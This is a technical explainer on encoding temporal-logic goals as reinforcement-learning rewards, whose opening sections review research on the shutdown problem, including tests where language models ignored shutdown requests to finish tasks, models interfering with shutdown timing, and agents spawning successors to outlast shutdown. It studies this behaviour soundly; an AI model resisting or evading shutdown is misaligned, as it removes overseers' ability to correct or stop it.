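When γ is close enough to 1, such a swap turns any reward that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing. Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training experience. In a new situation with many recurrent states, most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown.

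A one-off bonus on the automaton product avoids this multiplication, because no run can make the rewarded transition twice. But the theorem concerns the reward the agent has learned, not the one the designer wrote, so an agent trained with a one-off bonus could still come to value standing at the door.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the equal-likelihood assumption. He argues that trained systems learn general features, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because it never saw one in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point against an earlier argument by Turner and colleagues. It argues that what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour is little evidence of what this particular agent will do.

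Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get the button pressed. Thorstad replies that a shutdown request gives the agent information, so an agent that cares about people's wishes, or about avoiding disasters, may prefer to shut down once someone asks.

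This reply works only if the agent's objective includes something the request is relevant to. If a courier's only reward is 1 per step after delivery, the only thing it learns from the request that matters to it is that its reward may stop. So the objection is stronger against claims about AI systems in general than against this encoding.

The step penalty has the opposite effect, giving the agent a reason to end the run sooner. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which the agent heads for an inescapable "death" state as soon as it can. Such an agent doesn't resist shutdown, but it also doesn't do its job.

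Tests of current language models mostly concern goals that are still open. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of programming and computer tasks, and gave the models a way to check that a request was genuine. In 63,000 such tests of seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set.

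In 12 to 26 per cent of the failures, the model explained that the task had priority, and in 5 to 14 per cent, that the task was nearly finished. On one set of tasks, models gave no reason for more than half of the failures. In all three settings, models resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled. Cancellation removes the goal, so this fits the idea that models carry on partly because the goal is unfinished. It isn't proof, because the requests also differ in wording, and a model's stated reason may not be what drives it.

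The tests don't measure what happens after a goal is settled, which is where one-off and recurring rewards come apart.

### Training for indifference to run length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a different remedy. They train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent should choose between available lengths at random, then do as well as possible within that length.

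Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, test this in small grids where agents collect coins. In their example, a run lasts two steps by default, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing a button delays shutdown by one step, which brings a coin worth 4 within reach. If the reward is the coin's value, the agent should always press the button.

Their reward function places the agent in the same grid many times in a row. In the i-th of these runs, a coin of value c pays

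λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of its chosen length, k is the number of available lengths, a is how many times it has already chosen this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long run, since 2/2 and 4/4 are both 1. The factor with λ discourages choosing the same length repeatedly. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, choosing the same length again in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately and does best by choosing at random.

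Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy with the highest expected return under this reward gives each length the same probability and collects as much as possible at each. The construction works only if something is achievable at every length, and Cullen and colleagues design their grids to meet this condition. F door fails the condition when the run is too short to reach the door, because m is then 0 and the formula is undefined.

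A newer version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with probability 0.995 and Llama with probability 0.789. After training, both chose it with probability close to 0.5 on new kinds of task, and still picked the better option at each length.

A harder test let the models give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. Suppose an agent scores 2 in a short run and 10 in a long one, each with probability 0.5, for an average of 6. By interfering, it could raise the probability of the long run to 0.9 but lose a point at either length, for an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. An agent that maximises its average score would interfere, but one that treats run length as beyond its control would not. On such prompts, Qwen interfered with an average probability of 0.62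 before training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's average fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The training prompts involved no such gambles, so this is decent evidence that the indifference carries over, though the models still interfere fairly often. Llama also became less likely to affect its shutdown time when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent indifferent to the length of its run ignores the extra good it could often do in a longer one. In his version of the grid, pressing the button lets the agent collect both coins instead of one, yet the trained agent presses it only half the time. The loss grows without limit as the later coins become more valuable. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a courier trained this way may not go out of its way to recharge.

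Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, because it compares the agent only with what was possible at the run length it chose. Thornley argues elsewhere that such agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but the experiments haven't tested this. How much any loss of ordinary usefulness matters depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without the training, which Thorstad disputes.

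An agent that is indifferent to run length might still create other agents to continue its work after shutdown. A reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that the training doesn't guarantee against this. It argues that exact copies would share the indifference, that making different agents would be hard, and that people would probably notice the attempt because the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide it.

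## What discounting and averaging preserve

The way a run ends can change which policy a reward favours. On endless runs, the rule that turns the rewards into a single number can do the same. Let T again be the step at which g first holds, and let γᵀ count as 0 if g never holds. For F g, the three usual encodings have these expected returns:

| Encoding | Plain total | Discounted total | Long-run average |
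|---|---|---|---|
| One-off bonus of 1 at step T | satisfaction probability | E[γᵀ] | 0 |
| Recurring bonus of 1 from step T on | infinite if success is possible | E[γᵀ]/(1 − γ) | satisfaction probability |
| Penalty of 1 per step until T | −E[T] | −(1 − E[γᵀ])/(1 − γ) | satisfaction probability − 1 |

The plain total gives the satisfaction probability only if the bonus stops, whereas the average needs a bonus that continues forever. Because the average divides by the number of steps, a single reward adds nothing to the long-run average, while a reward at every step after arrival averages 1 whether the courier arrives at step 10 or step 10,000. An endless bonus makes the plain total grow without limit, but it does no harm to the average. With a recurring bonus and averaging, F g passes all three checks.

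This holds only for endless runs. Over 100 steps, the average is the recurring total divided by 100. The courier's earlier fast route, which loses one parcel in five, would average 0.72, and the slow, certain route 0.60.

Discounting keeps the return finite under every encoding, but every entry in that column depends on E[γᵀ], so all three encodings favour early arrival. γᵀ can be read as the probability that a machine survives T steps if it has a 1 − γ chance of breaking down permanently at each step. The discounted one-off bonus therefore measures the probability of reaching the door before an imaginary breakdown. At γ = 0.99, this breakdown comes after about 100 steps on average, and the courier hurries to arrive before it.

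The same number is also a weighted average over deadlines:

E[γᵀ] = (1 − γ) × (P(T ≤ 0) + γP(T ≤ 1) + γ²P(T ≤ 2) + …)

A recurring bonus over a fixed horizon gives equal weight to every deadline up to the horizon. Discounting includes all deadlines but gives earlier ones more weight, so the discounted sum weights P(T ≤ k), the probability of reaching g by step k, more heavily when k is small. The probability that F g holds is the limit of P(T ≤ k) as k grows, and that limit is not a term in the discounted sum.

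### Why no discounted reward suits every environment

Suppose the courier can drop its parcel down a chute, which delivers it in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise destroys it. The courier can also wait for a lift that comes with probability 0.01 at each step and always leads straight to the door. Waiting for the lift satisfies F door with probability 1, so it is the better choice.

With a discounted one-off bonus, the chute scores 0.9γ. If the lift comes with probability p per step, waiting for it scores

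pγ/(1 − (1 − p)γ).

At γ = 0.99, the chute scores 0.89 and the lift 0.50, so the courier uses the chute. The lift scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9989, or above about 0.99989 if the lift comes with probability 0.001 per step. In general, the lift scores higher only if 1/(1 − γ) is more than about nine times the average wait, or about 99 times the average wait if the chute worked 99 times in 100.

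For any building with finitely many squares, some γ is high enough. But the designer has to choose γ without knowing the transition probabilities, and for every choice there is a building where the lift is so slow that γ is too low.

A cleverer reward doesn't help. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine with a discounted return preserves optimality for F g across all transition probabilities. Their proof assumes that such a machine exists and derives a contradiction. With the chute and the lift, it goes like this:

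1. Take a building where the chute always works and the lift never comes. Only the chute can meet the goal, so using it must score higher than waiting forever, by some margin ε.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all the remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now let the lift come, but so rarely that a waiting courier is almost certainly still waiting at step t. Its rewards up to then are the same as if the lift never came, so the chute still scores higher.
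4. Finally, let the chute destroy a tiny fraction of parcels. If the fraction is small enough, the chute keeps its higher score, although only the lift is now certain to deliver.

The machine can't adapt to these changes, because the designer fixed it without knowing the probabilities. The proof doesn't require the machine to have finitely many states, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. With small changes, the proof also works for G s.

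It does require the rewards to stay within a fixed range. A bonus of 1/γᵀ for arriving at step T would cancel the discounting and give every successful run a return of 1. At γ = 0.99, though, this bonus would be about 23,000 for an arrival at step 1,000, and it would keep growing with the delay. Using it amounts to using the undiscounted total, and it gives up the bounded rewards that make discounted learning manageable.

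### The machine that works with averaging

For the long-run average, Alur and colleagues give a two-state machine that outputs 0 until g first holds, then 1 at every step. The standard translation of F door produces the same machine. For G s, they replace each reward r with 1 − r, which gives the averaged reward described earlier.

Under these machines, every policy's expected average equals its satisfaction probability, so a policy within 0.01 of the best average is also within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability. The machines read only labels such as "door" and "wet", so the same two machines work in every building. No single machine of this kind works for GF g, although *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) constructs average-reward machines for all LTL goals that also use the environment's states.

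The drawback is that, in general, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal average reward after a fixed number of samples. The average equals the satisfaction probability, so such an algorithm would also guarantee a nearly optimal probability of satisfying F g, which no algorithm can do.

### Why the guarantee fails

Yang and colleagues proved that, among LTL goals, only finitary ones allow a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

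They also calculate how many samples their example with two rare moves requires. If the rare moves have probability p and the algorithm may fail with probability at most δ, it needs at least

log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. With δ at 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p at one in a million.

The argument extends to every goal that isn't finitary, because each has a loop where staying forever gives one verdict, but leaving after any number of rounds can still give the opposite verdict. For F g, the loop never reaches g, and for G s, s holds throughout the loop. Yang and colleagues place rare exits on such a loop and build two environments that differ only in which action leads to which exit.

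They tested several published algorithms on F g in an environment of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. An engineer who doesn't know p therefore can't tell whether a training run was long enough.

Discounted returns avoid the problem because they barely depend on the distant future. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) turn this into a general condition. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC algorithm, and use this to show that the discounted return of a simple reward machine has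 one.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the first 917 steps determine the discounted return to within ε = 0.01. A temporal goal gives every run a score of 0 or 1, so if it is uniformly continuous, setting ε to 0.5 gives a horizon H such that runs with the same first H steps have the same score. Those steps settle the goal, so only finitary temporal goals are uniformly continuous. Discounted rewards are learnable because later events hardly affect the return, and for the same reason they undervalue a lift that comes late.

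### Changing the environment as well

A translation can also change the environment, for instance by adding automaton states or random endings. Alur and colleagues allow such changes as long as a simulator can run the new environment step by step without knowing the transition probabilities. A translation is robust if policies whose return is close enough to the best also have close to the best probability of satisfying the goal. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation from G s to discounted rewards is robust, even with these changes to the environment.

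Suppose the courier has to stay dry forever and can park in either of two bays. One is always dry, and the other floods with a probability of one in a million per step. The satisfaction probability is 1 in the dry bay and 0 in the other, because the other is certain to flood eventually. If the bays swap risks, these values swap too, even though no transition probability changes by more than one in a million.

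A discounted return can't jump like this. With a safe-step bonus and γ = 0.99, the returns of the two bays differ by only about 0.01 per cent. A learner that can't tell the bays apart therefore loses almost no return by choosing the wrong one, even though it would lose everything under the original goal.

If the courier works for far fewer than a million steps, the two bays are almost equally good in practice, but the earlier goal "dry for the whole shift" would express that without discounting.

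### Guarantees that need more knowledge

Research from 2025 and 2026 clarifies what extra information would remove these limits, which otherwise still hold. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) uses the expected conditional distance, which is roughly the average time taken to reach the target when the agent does reach it. In these games, one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. An MDP is the special case with one player.

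If the players know this distance, they can learn nearly optimal strategies from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the distance, the numbers of states and actions, and the required accuracy and confidence. This works even if each player uses its own algorithm and doesn't see the states in which the other player moves. But both players must cooperate during learning, because otherwise the defending player could hide how it would really play and make the training useless.

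A designer who knows the distance can replace F g with a deadline. Suppose that under the best policy, successful runs take D = 100 steps on average. At most 5 per cent of them can take 2,000 steps or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 100. A deadline of 2,000 steps therefore loses at most 5 per cent of the successes.

The same information helps a designer choose γ. The best policy for F g has a discounted return of at least γᴰ times its satisfaction probability, and no policy's discounted return can exceed its own satisfaction probability. So the policy that maximises the discounted one-off bonus must reach the goal with at least γᴰ times the best possible probability. With D at 100, γᴰ is 0.37 for γ = 0.99 and 0.99 for γ = 0.9999. A designer who knows roughly how long success takes can therefore choose γ to limit how much probability of success the policy gives up for speed,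 although the result is only approximately optimal.

Other useful facts include the smallest nonzero transition probability and which transitions are possible. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives sample guarantees for goals that must recur, and these guarantees also depend on structural properties of the environment.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses no rewards and replaces prior knowledge with a guess that changes at each stage. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ. It then explores, builds a partial model of the environment and computes a policy. It aims to be within 1/2ᵏ of the best satisfaction probability, with at most a 1/2ᵏ chance of failure.

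At some stage the guess becomes low enough to be true. Later, the tolerance falls below the gap between the best and next-best policies, and from then on any policy within the tolerance is exactly optimal. The stages' failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies after some stage.

The learner doesn't detect when it has reached that stage, so this isn't a PAC guarantee. The worst-case bound on the gap is also tiny. For a building with 50 squares, four actions and probabilities in tenths, the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁵⁰, and the tolerance would take more than 1,800 stages to fall that low.

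In practice the algorithm did much better. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policy's success rate typically stopped changing at the second stage. On one of them, the algorithm found an optimal policy long before it could confirm that the policy was optimal, because its upper and lower bounds on the best satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16.

### Discounting the goal itself

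Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, change the goal instead of looking for a faithful reward. They use discounted LTL, a logic that Almagor, Boker and Kupferman introduced for checking systems with known behaviour. It keeps the formulas of LTL but gives each run a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. With a discount factor λ below 1:

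- F door has the value λⁿ if the courier first reaches the door at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- G not-wet has the value 1 − λⁿ if the courier first gets wet at step n, and 1 if it never does.
- The value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ and ψ" takes the lower of the two values, and "φ or ψ" takes the higher.

This logic does have a PAC algorithm. At λ = 0.99, the first 459 steps determine a formula's value to within 0.01, so the learner can treat the task as one with 459 steps. It remembers all the labels so far and receives the formula's value as a reward at the end. The algorithm is impractical because there are too many possible label histories.

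If every operator in a formula has the same λ, Alur, Bastani and colleagues can also turn the formula into a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value on every run. For F door, the machine can give 1 − λ at every step from arrival on, because those rewards, once discounted, add up to λⁿ. For G not-wet, it can give 1 − λ at every step until the first violation. Apart from the factor 1 − λ, these are the recurring bonus and the safe-step bonus. So for these simple goals, an agent with the standard discounted rewards is already maximising the discounted LTL value.

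That is an advantage. A designer who is going to use discounting anyway can see its effect in the formula, and often wants the agent to act promptly. But changing the goal has several drawbacks.

At λ = 0.99, the courier still prefers the chute to the lift, because the values of F door are still 0.89 and 0.50. For G not-wet, delaying a failure scores almost as high as preventing it. A courier that always gets wet at step 500 scores 0.993, which is higher than the 0.99 for one that stays dry forever with probability 0.99 and otherwise gets wet immediately.

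Combining goals causes further problems. Suppose the courier delivers its parcel at step 40 and first gets wet at step 200. F door then has the value 0.67, and G not-wet has the value 0.87. "F door and G not-wet" takes the lower value, 0.67, so the run scores the same as if the courier had stayed dry forever. Under ordinary LTL, getting wet would have made the run a failure.

In discounted LTL, even a contradiction can have a positive value. "Always at the depot, and eventually not at the depot" is false on every run, but a courier that leaves the depot after about 69 steps scores nearly 0.5, because both halves then have values close to 0.5. The courier has to count its steps to do this, up to about 693 if λ is 0.999.

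When one formula uses different discount factors, the best policy can require unlimited memory. In an example from Alur, Bastani and colleagues, the agent waits for a random time, then chooses how long to stay in one place before moving permanently to another. With discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the best stay is about 70 steps after a wait of one step, and about 132 after a wait of 100. The agent therefore has to remember how long it waited, and the wait has no upper limit. Policies with finite memory can come as close to the best value as desired, but at the time of the paper it was an open question whether the best policy could be computed, even with known transition probabilities.

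A deadline also makes the goal learnable, and the goal is still either met or not met. "Door within 500 steps" favours the lift over the chute, because the lift comes within that time with probability 0.993. Discounted LTL avoids the deadline's sharp cutoff, so it suits a designer whose parcels lose value gradually, as a hot meal does, and who would accept a lower chance of delivery for faster delivery.

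## Goals that must be met again and again

The long-run average works for F door because a single arrival starts a reward that never stops. GF depot requires the courier to keep returning to the depot forever. No single visit settles this goal, because any visit could be the last. If the courier earns a reward for each visit, its average reward depends on how often it visits, but the goal doesn't require any particular frequency.

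### How an automaton accepts an endless run

A Büchi automaton accepts an endless run that returns to an accepting state infinitely often. Some versions mark transitions as accepting instead of states. With accepting transitions, one state with two loops is enough for GF depot. The automaton takes the accepting loop on every step at the depot and the non-accepting loop on all other steps. If the courier visits the depot a million times and then never again, the automaton rejects the run.

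The goal "eventually at the depot for good", written FG depot, is harder to track because it depends on when the courier returns for the last time, and no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise that moment. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton gives the agent an extra action, which Abate and colleagues describe as a guess that the courier will stay from now on. If the courier leaves after the agent takes this action, the automaton rejects the run. Suitable automata of this kind are "good for MDPs", which means that the agent can make the guess during the run without lowering the probability of satisfying the goal.

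### Rewarding every visit

The simplest reward gives 1 for each accepting transition, but it favours the wrong policy in the earlier comparison. The steady policy visits the depot every tenth step and averages 0.1 per step. The gamble has a 0.5 probability of staying at the depot forever and otherwise never gets there, so it averages 0.5 per step.

Discounting doesn't help, because the gamble returns at least five times as much as the steady policy at every γ. At γ = 0.99, for example, the gamble returns about 49.5 and the steady policy about 9.5. The designer therefore can't repair the ranking by raising γ, as they could for F door in any one building.

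Hahn and colleagues found the same fault in the first method to use model-free reinforcement learning for such goals, which Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014. The method uses a Rabin automaton, which has several pairs of transition sets, one "bad" and one "good" in each pair. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. For each pair, the method defines a separate reward that penalizes bad transitions and gives a bonus for good ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy is certain to meet the goal, one of these rewards leads to such a policy when the penalty is large enough and γ is close enough to 1.

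In the first counterexample, an agent moves on a two-by-two grid. Suppose the agent is a courier that starts in one corner, the opposite corner is flooded, and each of the other two has a charging bay. The goal is to end up staying in either bay without ever entering the flooded corner. At each step the courier can rest or move. If it moves, it goes along the row with probability p and along the column otherwise.

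The courier can meet the goal for certain by going once and then resting. But each Rabin pair covers only one bay, so a courier rewarded for one bay has a reason to leave the other and risk the flooded corner. The chance of ending up in the rewarded bay is at most 1/(2 − p) for one pair and 1/(1 + p) for the other. When p is 0.5, both limits are 2/3, so a courier that maximises either reward ends up in the flooded corner in one run out of three.

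The other counterexample has a single pair with no bad transitions, so there is no penalty to adjust. A safe action meets the goal with probability 1. A risky action leads to one of two green cells, the first with probability p. When p is above 0.5, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risky action, although that policy is not optimal for the goal.

### Why reading the labels is not enough

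A more elaborate machine doesn't solve the problem if it reads only labels such as "depot". Alur and colleagues prove that no such reward machine preserves optimality for GF g under the long-run average. For the courier, their argument goes like this:

1. Compare a courier that is always at the depot with one that never is. The machine has finitely many states, so in each case it ends up repeating a cycle. The cycle for "always" must average more than the cycle for "never", by some margin ε, or the machine would fail in a building that offers only these two options.
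2. Now take a courier that visits the depot once, stays away for m steps, and repeats this forever. It meets the goal. But if m is large, the machine spends nearly all its time in a cycle for "never", so the average is within ε/2 of that cycle's.
3. Finally, offer a gamble that keeps the courier at the depot forever with a probability just below 1, and otherwise never lets it return. If the probability is close enough to 1, the gamble still has the higher average, although only the rare visitor is certain to meet the goal.

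For F g, discounting failed because success could come too late. Averaging fails for GF g because successes can be too rare.

### A small chance of stopping at each visit

The repair by Hahn and colleagues replaces "infinitely often" with "eventually", which a one-off reward can express. It adds a new sink to the automaton product. Each accepting transition leads to this sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number just below 1, and to its usual destinations with their original probabilities multiplied by ζ. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and nothing otherwise.

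After n visits to the depot, the courier has avoided the sink with probability ζⁿ. If the visits never stop, this probability shrinks to 0, so the courier reaches the sink with probability 1. The steady policy is therefore worth 1 and the gamble 0.5, as the goal requires. A policy that visits the depot every 10,000 steps is also worth 1, because the time between visits doesn't affect its reward. The simulator can produce the extra transitions without a model of how the wheels slip, since it only has to draw a random number at each accepting transition.

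The expected return can't exceed 1, but visits that later stop still count for something. A run with n visits and then no more is worth 1 − ζⁿ, although it fails the goal. Raising ζ shrinks this leak but delays the reward:

| ζ | Value of 20 visits, then none | Average number of visits before the sink, if visits never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
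| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

Hahn and colleagues prove that a high enough ζ always exists. For a given policy, let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a part of the product that it never leaves. The probability of reaching the sink is at least the satisfaction probability, and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f. If the best policy's satisfaction probability is δ higher than the next best's, any ζ with (1 − ζ)f < δ gives the right ranking. If f is 20 and δ is 0.05, this condition requires ζ to be above 0.9975.

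Both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. Alur and colleagues describe this as the main drawback of the method, and note that in practice people pick a large default. So for any fixed ζ, the construction fails the first check in some buildings. But any ζ works in a building where some policy is certain to meet the goal, because only such policies reach the sink with probability 1.

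The leak also lets the agent earn reward after the environment has settled the goal as false. Suppose the courier's battery can no longer be charged and will last for at most 20 more visits. GF depot is false whatever the courier does, but at ζ = 0.99 the courier can still gain 0.18 by making those visits. The third check therefore fails too.

Hahn and colleagues tested the leak on a 41-state model they call "deferred", in which the agent chooses between two chains. One has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a place where they never occur again. The other has none until it reaches a place where they recur forever. They trained a Q-learning agent for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged the results of five experiments.

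At low values of ζ, the agent valued the chains equally and mixed them, so it met the goal half the time. As ζ rose, its success probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The learned value of the misleading chain kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999. In theory, the better chain has the higher value at every ζ because it is certain to meet the goal. But at ζ = 0.5, 20 temporary visits give a value within a millionth of 1, which a learner working from samples can't distinguish from 1.

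Ties between actions can also keep an agent from meeting its goal. Suppose an agent in a single state can choose between an accepting loop and a non-accepting one. Both choices have the value 1, because the agent can take the non-accepting loop now and still take the accepting one later. If it always chooses the non-accepting loop, it never meets its goal. Hahn and colleagues' software therefore chooses at random among the actions with the highest value, so the agent keeps taking the accepting loop from time to time.

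### Discounting at visits instead of at steps

When ζ is high, the reward comes so late that training needs long episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) keeps the chance of stopping but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the run stops there. A run that would otherwise visit accepting transitions forever stops after 1/(1 − ζ) visits on average, so the expected total reward is exactly 1/(1 − ζ) times the probability of reaching the sink in the earlier construction. The ranking of policies stays the same, and the agent receives its first reward at its first visit.

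The random stop is then unnecessary. It lets the run survive i visits with probability ζⁱ, so the expected total is the same if the run always continues and successive visits give rewards of 1, ζ, ζ² and so on. The reward shrinks with each visit, not with each step. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin et al., 2023) calls this kind of scheme eventual discounting. With ζ at 0.99, endless visits return a total of 100 however far apart they are, while 20 visits and then no more return about 18. This is the same leak of 0.18, multiplied by 100.

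Eventual discounting, like the undiscounted one-off bonus for F door, gives the courier no reason to hurry. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors, which, among other effects, restores a slight preference for speed. In accepting states the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is closer to 1. As γ approaches 1, with γ_B chosen to suit γ, the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability.

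The gap between the two factors matters. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai's machine for signal temporal logic, described earlier, sets them to 1 − r and 1 − r². Suppose the courier starts at the depot and returns at regular intervals. With those settings, its return is as follows, where the correct value is 1 and the gamble is always worth 0.5:

| r | γ_B | γ | Visit every 10 steps | Visit every 100 steps |
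|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With both discount factors at 0.99, the courier that visits every 10 steps would get a value of only 0.10, and raising both factors together wouldn't help. The factor for ordinary steps has to be so close to 1 that even a long round trip discounts the value less than a single visit does. How long a round trip can be depends on the building, so the designer again has to know something about the transition probabilities.

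This scheme is closely related to the random stop. Alur and colleagues show that any reward with several discount factors is equivalent to one that uses only the highest factor and ends some runs at random. At a state with a lower factor, the run ends with probability 1 minus the ratio of that factor to the highest. With factors of 0.99 and 0.9999, each accepting visit ends the run with probability 1 − 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.0099. The translation also raises the reward at those visits by about 1 per cent to keep the returns equal.

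In the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) objects that existing methods leave the choice of such parameters unclear and need too many samples. Shao's response is to base the reward on a counter. In a simple version, the product counts the courier's visits up to a limit K and gives no reward until the count reaches K. If K is 21, a policy whose visits stop after 20 receives no reward. This removes the leak without moving ζ closer to 1.

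A counter enlarges the state space and delays the first reward. With K at 21, a building with 50 squares and a one-state automaton has 50 × 22 = 1,100 joint states instead of 50. Another building may allow 30 visits before the visits stop, so no fixed K removes the leak in every building.

### Rewarding a route that keeps returning

Every scheme so far has a parameter that must be set to suit the building. Alur and colleagues left open whether a translation could avoid such a parameter if it used the long-run average reward and could build a different machine for each set of squares and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for every LTL goal.

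They first show why the reward needs memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. One car visits it and then drives around a loop forever, while another drives around the same loop without ever visiting. A reward that depends only on the current move is the same for both cars on every lap, and a single visit doesn't change a long-run average. The two cars therefore score the same, although only one meets the goal. This holds even if the designer knows every transition probability.

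The machine has to reward the right thing as well as have memory. If it gives 1 for GF depot whenever the courier is in a part of the building where it could keep returning to the depot, the courier can circle in the corridor forever, collecting 1 at every step without ever visiting the depot.

Le and colleagues close this gap by fixing in advance a routine that assigns one action to each joint state in some region. A courier that follows the routine stays in the region and, with probability 1, visits every state there again and again, including an accepting one. The machine gives a reward of 1 at each step while the courier follows the routine. Once the courier departs from the routine, the machine moves to a sink and gives 0 forever.

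A courier on a ten-step round trip now earns ten rewards per round instead of one. Its average reward per step is 1, the same as for a courier parked at the depot, so the frequency of visits no longer matters. Temporary visits don't matter either, because rewards from any finite initial period don't affect the long-run average. No policy's average exceeds its satisfaction probability, and for every policy there is another whose average is at least the first policy's satisfaction probability. The two objectives therefore have the same maximum, and a policy within 0.01 of the best average is within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

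This version assumes the designer knows which moves are possible, but not how likely they are. Without that knowledge, the machine has to record every transition that occurs and compute routines from those. If the courier departs from a routine, it can earn rewards again only after discovering a new transition. With probability 1, the machine eventually records every transition that matters for the routine the courier settles into.

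The drawback is that the machine can be very large. In a building with 50 squares and four actions, there are 50 × 4 × 50 = 10,000 conceivable transitions for GF depot, and the machine may need a separate state for each set of these transitions, up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states in all. When the possible moves are known, the machine is only about as large as the automaton for the goal.

These machines read the squares and actions as well as the labels, so each building needs its own machine. Alur and colleagues' proof that labels are not enough concerns a single machine for all buildings, so none of this contradicts it.

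The routine passes the first two checks but can fail the third. Suppose the courier drives around a one-way loop through the depot, and each stretch has two lanes that lead to the same next square. The courier can't avoid returning to the depot, so the goal is settled as true before the first step. But the routine includes only one lane on each stretch. If the courier uses the other one, its average drops from 1 to 0. The courier therefore has a strong reason to stay in the routine's lane, even though the choice of lane makes no difference to the goal.

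Le and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns optimal policies in the limit. It solves a series of discounted problems, one per stage. In stage k, the discount factor γ is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance is 1/k, and the stage fails with probability at most 1/k². As with the staged algorithm for F g described earlier, with probability 1 there is a stage after which every policy is optimal, but no fixed number of steps guarantees a nearly optimal one.

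### Learning in one uninterrupted run

Most of these methods train in episodes and return the agent to the start after each one. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study an agent that learns in one endless run without such resets. They assume that the building is communicating, meaning the courier can get from any square to any other, so it can't have a stairwell with no way out. They also assume that no bad start can spoil the goal, meaning a run that meets the goal still meets it when any finite sequence of steps is added in front. F door, GF depot and FG depot qualify, but G not-wet does not.

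Under these assumptions, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. If the courier can meet the goal in some part of the building, it can always get there and do so. It then has no reason to gamble on the depot, because it can go back if it ends up in the wrong place. A reward of 1 per accepting transition, which fails in general, now selects policies that meet the goal. The reward still favours frequent visits, but this no longer lowers the chance of success.

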